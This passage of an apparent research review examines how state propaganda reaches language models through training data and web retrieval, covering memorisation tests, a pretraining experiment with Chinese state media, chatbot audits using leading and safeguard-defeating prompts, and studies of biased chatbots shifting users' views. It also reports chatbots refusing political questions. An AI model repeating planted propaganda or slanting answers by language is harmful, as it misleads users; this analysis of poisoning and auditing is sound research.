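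The fact that the archive contains these pages does not prove that any developer trained a model on them. Developers choose which of the archive's releases to use, filter the pages they take, and can block a known propaganda site by its address. Searching an openly published training set for the network's addresses would be a more direct test, provided the set came from recent crawls.

DFRLab also tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had not fine-tuned into an assistant. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. A model that reproduces a long article was almost certainly trained on it, because the exact wording is too hard to guess. The network published most of its articles after December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so the researchers had to test older propaganda.

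Researchers chose a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. This is good evidence that Meta's training data included Russian state propaganda, but it does not show how Llama answers questions about the laboratories, since a model can memorise an article along with others that debunk it.

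Other campaigns left little or no trace in the model. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but Llama did not reproduce any of the text DFRLab tried. DFRLab also checked archived pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names. Those pages had no article text because it loads through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on such scripts, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War.

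DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that archiving does not guarantee use in training. That is true, but the test is weak evidence for it because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly text that appears many times. Llama may have been trained on those pages without being able to reproduce them. DFRLab also claims that "LLM training data has already been compromised", which goes further than its evidence. It found state propaganda in an archive and a few pieces of it in one model, but did not measure any change in the model's answers.

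### Chinese state media in an open training set

To link propaganda in training data to slanted answers, researchers need propaganda they can recognise wherever it reappears. China is a suitable case because its newspapers often print articles from the same government scripts. Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026).

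They began with two collections of state-coordinated text. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, these were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. The researchers looked for matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set drawn from the web. They split each document into sequences of five words and compared documents with the formula

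similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are lists of how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if they have no sequence in common and 1 if they are identical. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the authors' companion website, gives the threshold for a match as 0.2. Two articles with 500 different sequences each would reach it by sharing 100 of them.

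About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was much higher among documents about politics, reaching 24% for those that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee). This concentration probably matters more than the overall figure, because a model learns what to say about the party mainly from text about the party.

The study's best-known comparison is that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the training set as Chinese Wikipedia. This somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because the researchers counted state text wherever it appeared, including copies on unrelated websites, but counted Wikipedia only at its own web address. The threshold of 0.2 may also let in pages that quote state media at length to criticise it.

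Searching by outlet gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, another family of open training sets, for state media web addresses. State outlets supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages and 1.0% of Russian ones. The two counts used different training sets, but reposting probably explains much of the gap. Brandon Stewart, the Nature paper's corresponding author, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages. If so, a developer who blocked every official outlet would still train on most of the scripted text.

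Li and colleagues found far higher shares in some smaller languages, including 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. These figures cover state media from every country, including public broadcasters with editorial independence. In Norwegian Nynorsk, for example, state media supplied 7.7% of pages, but none of those pages came from a government-controlled outlet.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

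Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete distinctive phrases from memory. They gave the models the first half of each 20-word phrase, using 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page of the companion site, they counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's version into the original would mean changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

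The five models, from the GPT and Claude families, completed 3% to 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the general web. These results are strong evidence that the companies trained on pages containing official language, but weaker evidence about which pages, because a party slogan can appear in a newspaper, a school website or a dissident's blog. Some slogans are also formulaic enough for a model to guess part of the ending, and the scoring rule would accept a rough guess.

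### Adding state news to a model

To test whether state-coordinated text changes what a model says about China, which the matching and memory tests don't show, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They picked it because its training data contained almost no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. They then asked the further-trained model and an unmodified copy the same questions about Chinese politics and compared the answers in pairs.

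After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000 articles, it called China a democracy and used the party's term, "people's democracy", while the ordinary copy called China an autocracy. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

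This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and observed the result, so most of the causal argument rests on it. As controls, the researchers trained other copies of the model on unscripted state media and on general Chinese web text. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and that scripted news had the strongest effect. Part of the 80% therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The general web text also contained some state-coordinated material, so the control does not cleanly separate the effect of that material from the effect of Chinese text in general.

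The figure of 6,400 articles is less alarming than it may sound, because the articles were all of the added text rather than a small share of a normal training set, and they were added at the end of training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* urges caution because recently added documents influence a model more. The 80% figure measures only how often one answer was more favourable than the other, and some of those differences may have been slight.

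### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers wrote 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether a certain leader is good, and asked GPT and Claude models each one in both languages. According to *Model Audit* on the companion site, GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair from the GPT models was more favorable to its subject, and Claude Opus did the same for the Claude models, so each also judged its own answers. On questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favorable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, Osmonbekov reports.

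Nine human judges, who did not know which language an answer came from, picked the Chinese one in 75.3% of comparisons about China but only 52.8% of comparisons about other countries, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The lower figure for other countries shows that the models were not simply more polite in Chinese about every country.

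Researchers may ask blunter questions than ordinary users do, so the next study used 822 political questions that users had typed to ChatGPT in Chinese. The team translated them into English and repeated the comparison. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's government nearly 75% of the time for Claude Sonnet and about 68% of the time for GPT-4o. The gap therefore appears in ordinary use too, though people who ask an American chatbot about politics may not be typical of Chinese speakers.

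### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, the researchers tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, so that text in the language would mostly reflect that country's media. They asked the models roughly 135 questions about each country's politics, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the country's ranking in the World Press Freedom Index.

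Local-language answers were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Claude Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time in countries with the worst press-freedom ratings and 54% of the time in those with the best. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media also tend to be poorer and have less text online, either of which could affect how a model writes about them.

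### Repeating the tests on 2026 models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, so the models in the Nature paper were out of date when it appeared. *Model Audit*, a follow-up by the same authors, repeats the China comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, with a panel of six models as judges. It reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

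In the repetition, the authors also checked whether refusals explained the gap between languages. Some models refuse political questions, and a refusal usually loses to a real answer, so a difference in refusals between languages could look like a difference in opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language. The gap remained after the authors removed every question that a model had refused in either language.

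The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had an unusually small gap between languages: its Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one 59% of the time. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Model Audit* also compared models within the same language and found that the odds of DeepSeek giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model. Comparing a model's answers across languages therefore misses a slant that appears in all of them, whether it comes from the data or the developer.

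Newer models also completed more of the state media phrases, but some of that increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much as the old ones, and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. Comparisons within each model are safer, and they show that the newer models still recalled state phrases more often than general web text. The added-pretraining experiment still uses Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

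Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. *Cross-National Audit*, which explains the method, says the new chart adds China to the original 37 as a reference point.

### Other explanations for the gap

Models answer political questions differently in different languages even where no government controls the press. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the same political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and their measured ideology changed with the language.

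Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested this on a larger scale. They had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 subjects in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%. Most of the language effect depended on the subject, so no language leaned one way on everything. Systematic variation made up only 12% of all the variation, and the rest came from differences between prompts within the same language and subject.

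This weakens the inference from the Chinese and English answers. The control questions about other countries rule out the possibility that answers are warmer in Chinese on every subject, but people may write more kindly about their own country in their own language. If that were the whole explanation, however, the gap should be about as large in countries with a free press, and there the local-language answers won only 54% of the time. Amayuelas and colleagues also didn't ask about governments or leaders, so their results show that large language effects are common but don't explain this one.

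Public opinion is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three chatbots to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Each language's score was the chatbots' agreement with pro-Russian statements minus their agreement with pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Scores favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) than in Russian (−45.0). Countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian scores tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to give Ukraine less aid.

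The models may therefore reflect what a language's speakers think, regardless of who influenced those views. Chupilkin considers information warfare a possible cause but did not trace any text through training data. Some of the pattern could also be an artefact of his scale. A model that performs poorly in a language might give opposing statements similar ratings, which would bring its score closer to zero and make it look more pro-Russian. The highest score, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online.

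The developer's own fine-tuning might contribute too. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in freer ones. Some refusals cited local laws against insulting a king. Such caution could also soften the answers a model does give, and removing refusals from the data would not correct for that.

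Censorship could slant a model even without propaganda. If a government deletes criticism and frightens people out of writing more, the remaining text is favourable on average even when officials wrote none of it. Filtering out state-coordinated articles would then leave much of the slant in place, because it can't restore the missing criticism. The Llama 2 experiment shows that scripted news can produce a gap like the one in commercial models, but not how much of the commercial gap it produced. A company could measure this by training two copies of a model, one without the documents that match scripted news, and asking both the same questions in Chinese.

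### Slant without a poisoner

Waight and colleagues, quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". China's government scripted its newspapers to persuade its own citizens, long before chatbots existed. On that reading, the slant is not training-data poisoning. They expect governments to try it deliberately once they see that it works.

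The balance of a training set can shift without anyone planning it. Li and colleagues divided state media into outlets that a government controls and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent publishers blocked crawlers while controlled ones mostly did not. State media of both kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on chatbots' answers in English may be slight.

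Four of the six studies by Waight and colleagues measured how favourable a model's answers are to a government, and none of the six measured division. Favourable answers could make a public's views more uniform, at least among people who believe them. Division is more likely between people who use different languages. Two neighbours in Kharkiv who asked the same chatbot about the war, one in Ukrainian and the other in Russian, could get noticeably different assessments, though Chupilkin did not test whether such answers change anyone's mind.

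Retrieval could widen that difference. Li and colleagues asked four models, in the languages of the rival claimants, who owned 251 disputed territories. When the models retrieved only state media from the claimant whose language the question used, their answers diverged more between languages than when they retrieved all the claimants' media. They diverged most when the models read articles that those countries publish in English for foreigners. Mixing the rival sources made the answers more consistent, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia about who holds the territory.

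## Audits of the chatbots and search summaries people use

Audits are the most common evidence about propaganda in AI products because anyone with a browser can question a chatbot and score its answers. The most widely quoted figures also come from audits, but they conflict. Chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in a third of their answers in one audit and in a twentieth in another.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

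The higher figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Analysts tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They presented each claim in three ways: an "innocent" prompt that was a neutral question about the claim, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt intended to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to defeat the chatbot's safeguards.

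The analysts scored an answer as a debunk if it refuted the claim, as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a caveat urging caution, and as a non-response otherwise. Of the 450 answers, 151 (34%) were misinformation, 217 (48%) were debunks and 82 (18%) were non-responses. When the analysts asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact. The app had never been available in Ukraine.

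NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI tools. But only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not. Two of the chatbots never show their sources, which would account for some of the missing links. The network also reposts other people's material, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in Russian state media. The audit is therefore good evidence that chatbots repeated claims the network had spread, but weaker evidence that they got them from the network.

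Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures from a similar test the following month. They typed 13 questions into the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each city to allow for randomness. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

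Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited the network, while Copilot cited it most but seldom endorsed its claims. So in this audit, repeating falsehoods and citing Pravda were largely separate problems. The citations were still a problem, because ten of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda said that reports conflicted, and only one warned readers that a Pravda site was known for disinformation.

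The audit collected 416 answers, but asking the same question again added little information. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions and in none of its answers to nine others. The result therefore rests mostly on the 13 questions asked. The researchers wrote eight of these themselves, and those eight covered only two Kremlin narratives, about NATO forces in Ukraine and American biological laboratories, according to *Full list of prompts and an example of a request*.

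### Larger audits and later systems

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tried to overcome the problem of small samples by automating their audit. Their software writes questions based on documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then scores the answers. They measure how often a model repeats a propaganda argument, how often it gives the Kremlin's view of an event without correcting it, and how often it cites a known propaganda outlet. They released the method and first results in May 2026 as *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the research in December.

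*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports on an audit that put 6,000 questions to each of five models, roughly three times each, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions drawn from propaganda matched a Kremlin narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models gave the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time. No model was best at everything. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

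Greene and Shapiro attribute the more alarming figures mainly to the small scale of the audits. A small set of questions can mislead, as Copilot's answers suggest. But Alyukov and colleagues also used a tiny set and got a low figure, while NewsGuard has repeated its general audit with fresh claims and kept getting high ones. It found 35% in August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported more than 28%. An unlucky choice of claims would not keep recurring, so a more likely reason is that NewsGuard consistently asks a harder kind of question.

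In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, a government-funded body, released a benchmark that tests models without web search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives, with neutral, biased and manipulative wording. It asked the questions in English, Estonian and Russian. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) adds that the narratives include the status of Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, so the benchmark tests political positions as well as facts.

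Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the answer repeated Russian talking points. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that monitors propaganda, validated its grading. Claude models took the top places. Favouritism by the Claude grader is unlikely to explain their whole lead, because the experts checked its grading. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* reports that the French company Mistral came 47th out of 60.

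The next month the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, about a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

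Of about 3,000 answers, 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6% helped the propagandists by endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The failure rate could be put at 17% or 47%, depending on whether that omission counts as a failure.

Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls these "frontier" models, but they included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are small versions. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired its model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its consumer product. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the study asked leading questions about made-up stories and found that chatbots play along about one time in six. This objection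 understates the result, since a chatbot should reject a story about soldiers' bodies in meat however the user words the question. But the audit may not describe what an ordinary user would have seen.

### Chatbots, search summaries and lists of links

Most of these audits don't include a comparison with ordinary search, which also returns propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does. In July 2026 the US broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since the previous December. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story and put all 30 to six chatbots with web access. NPR also collected results from four search engines and the AI search summaries from three of them.

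NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and treated them as failures. By this fairly strict rule, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories on average.

The summaries did worse overall, though they debunked a majority. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories they addressed, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

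To compare AI answers with lists of links, NPR counted only the worst failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. One sound link was enough for a page to pass, whether or not readers would have clicked on it. Chatbots still failed less often than search results, which is a strong result in their favour. The summaries failed more often than the links. Readers who stop at the summary may therefore have been safer with Google's and Microsoft's lists of links, although NPR's published comparison pools the three engines' summaries and Google's were clearly the best.

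Google disagreed with the method, saying many of the failed answers gave useful context and the questions were rare and unlike normal use. It also said it had updated some of the answers. Microsoft's search engine no longer shows a summary for the failed questions NPR passed on. Anyone who repeated the audit with the same questions would therefore find better scores, even if the companies had not fixed the underlying weakness.

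### One chatbot, three scores

Rare questions, which Google complained about, appear to be the main reason audits disagree. Copilot answered each of Alyukov and colleagues' questions eight times, and the appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* lists the citations for each question, so the effect can be measured.

| Kind of question | Copilot's answers | Answers citing Pravda | Rate |
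|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims, already widely debunked | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The overall rate depends on the mix:

rate = 0 × b + 0.20 × n + 0.50 × d

where b, n and d are the shares of broad questions, NewsGuard's questions and questions about details, and add up to 1. The researchers' own mix gives 27%. An auditor who asked 90% broad questions and 10% about details would report 5%, and one who reversed the proportions would report 45%. The chatbot, the day and the scoring rule would be the same in both audits.

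Neither auditor would be wrong. The lower figure is a better guide to what most people see, if most people ask broad questions, and the higher one measures how the chatbot performs when conditions favour the propagandist. Outsiders don't know the real mix of questions, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. An average could also hide the people who matter most here, those who have just seen an invented story on social media and will probably ask about its specific details.

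The wording of a question matters as well as its subject. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which prompts a chatbot to supply a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. However, they asked in April 2025, after NewsGuard had published a rebuttal of the story, so the chatbots may have had a better source available.

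Malign prompts account for less of the repetition of false claims than critics sometimes suggest. NewsGuard's report does not break down its 33% figure by prompt type, but the company excluded malign prompts from the headline figure in a later audit about China, and chatbots still repeated 24% of the claims in English.

### What counts as repeating a claim

Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeat a false claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules do not support this, because they count a refutation as a debunk even when the chatbot lists Pravda pages as sources. However, they count a false claim repeated with a caveat as misinformation. Outsiders can't check how consistently the analysts applied the rules, since NewsGuard did not publish the full set of prompts.

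In an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 of 570 answers contained the false story outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Counting the answers with disclaimers raises the rate from 27% to 32%, which is far too little to explain the difference between 33% and 5%.

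There is a case for counting answers that repeat a false claim even when they include a caveat. NPR describes an answer in which Meta AI attributed an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers to a real French magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, and many readers would have stopped before then.

Audits that count more kinds of failure report much higher rates. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that only about 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures must therefore have been for bias or choice of sources alone, which take more judgement to assess.

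Counting citations instead of claims can also raise the figure. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer may cite a page only to document what a government said, and a cited page may not have influenced the answer. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

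### Search, refusals and dates

Audits taken a year apart may test quite different products under the same name. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the monthly rate for chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots gained live web search, and their non-responses fell from 31% to zero.

If the three categories cover every answer, the share of answers that debunked false claims also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share answered falsely rose from 26% to 35%. Quality still declined, but by much less than the headline figure. Whether it is worse for a chatbot to be wrong more often or to refuse nearly a third of questions about the news depends on what users do after a refusal.

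A chatbot's web search can make its answer worse by finding a propaganda page or better by finding a fact-check. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, described cases in which a chatbot found the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, written in Turkish, and summarised it in English.

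### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues consider their results evidence against LLM grooming. If the Pravda network had groomed chatbots successfully, they argue, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions about the war. But the sites appeared only in answers about claims so obscure that reliable outlets had hardly covered them. On this view, a chatbot cites Pravda because a data void leaves it with no better sources. The remedy would be more journalism on neglected subjects and warnings from search engines when a query has few reliable results. The researchers also warn that exaggerating the threat helps the Kremlin's propagandists, who overstate their own influence to justify their budgets.

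NewsGuard agrees that data voids are a cause. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, titled a commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The company's closest thing to a reply is *AI and Data Voids* (2025) by Sadeghi, a NewsGuard editor, though it appeared some months before the academic article and so does not answer it directly. Sadeghi reports that nearly all the chatbots gave accurate answers about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered in detail, but that they failed on obscure stories. However, she argues that propagandists find such gaps and fill them on purpose.

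Propagandists can also invent a subject, which leaves their own pages as the only ones about it until someone debunks the story. In January 2025 Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Until then, the name had referred online to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Reliable outlets had no reason to write about a pilot who did not exist, so the only pages about him were the propagandists', and several chatbots repeated the story.

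The two explanations are therefore compatible, because a propagandist can groom chatbots by planting pages in a data void. The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues counts against the claim that the network has changed what chatbots say about Ukraine in general. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that planted pages influence chatbots where there are no competing pages, which is where one would expect them to work first.

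The researchers accept that somebody could create or target a void, but doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it reposts pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument about intent but a weak one about effect, since a network that reposts everything will fill voids without targeting them. NPR describes a working paper by the Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, which finds that AI tools are least accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and propagandists control how plentiful the questionable sources are.

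The disagreement affects which remedy companies should choose. If the Pravda network were the problem, they could block its addresses. But Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the network and still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. This favours filling gaps in reliable coverage over blocking domains. NewsGuard, which sells a live feed of debunked claims, also concludes that AI companies need one.

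Neither side's evidence bears much on training-data poisoning. A chatbot that cites a page has normally fetched it, and NewsGuard's own report describes the network as infiltrating "retrieved data" before discussing training. Miller says explicitly that Demos studied retrieval poisoning. Of the audits described here, only the Estonian benchmark tested every model with search switched off. A low score on it cannot come from retrieval, but the benchmark does not show whether anyone planted the slant in the training data.

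### Different answers for different groups

Almost all of these audits test for false content, not divisive content. A few come closer to measuring slant. Greene and Shapiro counted answers that give the Kremlin's view without correction, and the Estonian benchmark scores positions on disputed history. None of them tested whether an answer would make one group think worse of another. Audits in several languages are the most relevant to division because they compare what different groups are told.

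*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports NewsGuard's test of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. The chatbots repeated 24% of the claims in English and 33% in Mandarin. The subject made a bigger difference than the language. For claims about the West, the rates were 15% in English and 25% in Mandarin, and for claims about Taiwan, they were 33% and 38%. NewsGuard suggests that Chinese state media dominate the sources on Taiwan because international media report little local news from there.

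The analysts also counted stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. This count measures slant without relying on false claims, but it is crude because an answer can quote a phrase critically. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot went against the trend and repeated more of the false claims in English than in Mandarin.

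Chatbots can repeat false claims more often in English than in other languages. Euronews (2025) cites a French test in which Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral blamed differences between assistants with and without web search. Another possibility is that French outlets had debunked these stories more thoroughly than English-language ones had.

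This would also help explain mixed findings in small languages. Sadeghi mentions tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and attributes this to a shortage of reliable text. The opposite happened in Latvian. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked four AI services 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026, in three languages, over ten weeks. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives the share of the 18,263 answers that cited at least one source linked to a hostile state.

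| Language of the question | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Source owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

There is far less text online in Latvian than in English, but Latvian journalists cover their own election closely, which left no gap in reliable coverage. Results seem to depend on how well reliable outlets cover a subject in the language of the question, and even a small language can have good coverage of its own country's affairs.

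Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), an earlier and much smaller test by Latvian journalists, suggested a similar risk. It put four provocative questions to five free chatbots in Latvian and Russian, and Grok drew on Kremlin propaganda sources most often. Greene and Shapiro describe a related problem in the United States, where chatbots can give one group of voters worse information than another even when no propagandist is involved. With partners at the University of Pennsylvania, they asked commercial models about the rules for voting in the 2026 election, and every major model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

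The Latvian audit comes closest to measuring fragmentation. Many Latvian citizens speak Russian at home, and the election questions included minority rights and security, on which the two communities often disagree. Two voters who asked the same service the same question, one in Latvian and one in Russian, could have received answers based on different sources. The researchers counted those sources but did not test voters. The Russian and Latvian answers could still have agreed on the facts, because a chatbot may cite a Russian state outlet to contradict it.

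## Experiments on people who receive slanted answers

Audits can detect slanted chatbot answers, but finding out whether those answers change readers' minds takes an experiment. Researchers randomly assign some participants to receive slanted answers and give the rest balanced ones or none. In *FlippedRAG* and *DiscourseFlip*, answers slanted by planted pages moved participants' opinions by about a fifth of the scale. In most other experiments, researchers instead told the model which side to take.

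These experiments measure opinion on an issue, belief in a false claim, or dislike of the other side, and a shift in one is not evidence of a shift in another. To compare results from different scales, many researchers use

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

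### Democrats and Republicans with a biased chatbot

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues paid 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to discuss policy with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants did not know it might be biased.

In one task, people learned about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. They sent the chatbot about five messages on average. On policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger rightward shift compared with those who used the neutral version. Republicans who used the liberal version moved left. Republicans who used the conservative version showed no detectable shift, probably because most of them already agreed with it.

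The conservative version turned participants from both parties against policies that liberals usually support, but the liberal version had no more effect on views of these policies than the neutral one. The neutral version had moved both parties to the left, so even a chatbot that isn't told to take a side can influence people.

In the other task, participants divided a city's budget, asked the chatbot for advice and then revised their figures. Democrats advised by the conservative version took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and gave 5.5 points to veterans. Republicans advised by the liberal version added 5.0 points to education and took 6.6 from public safety.

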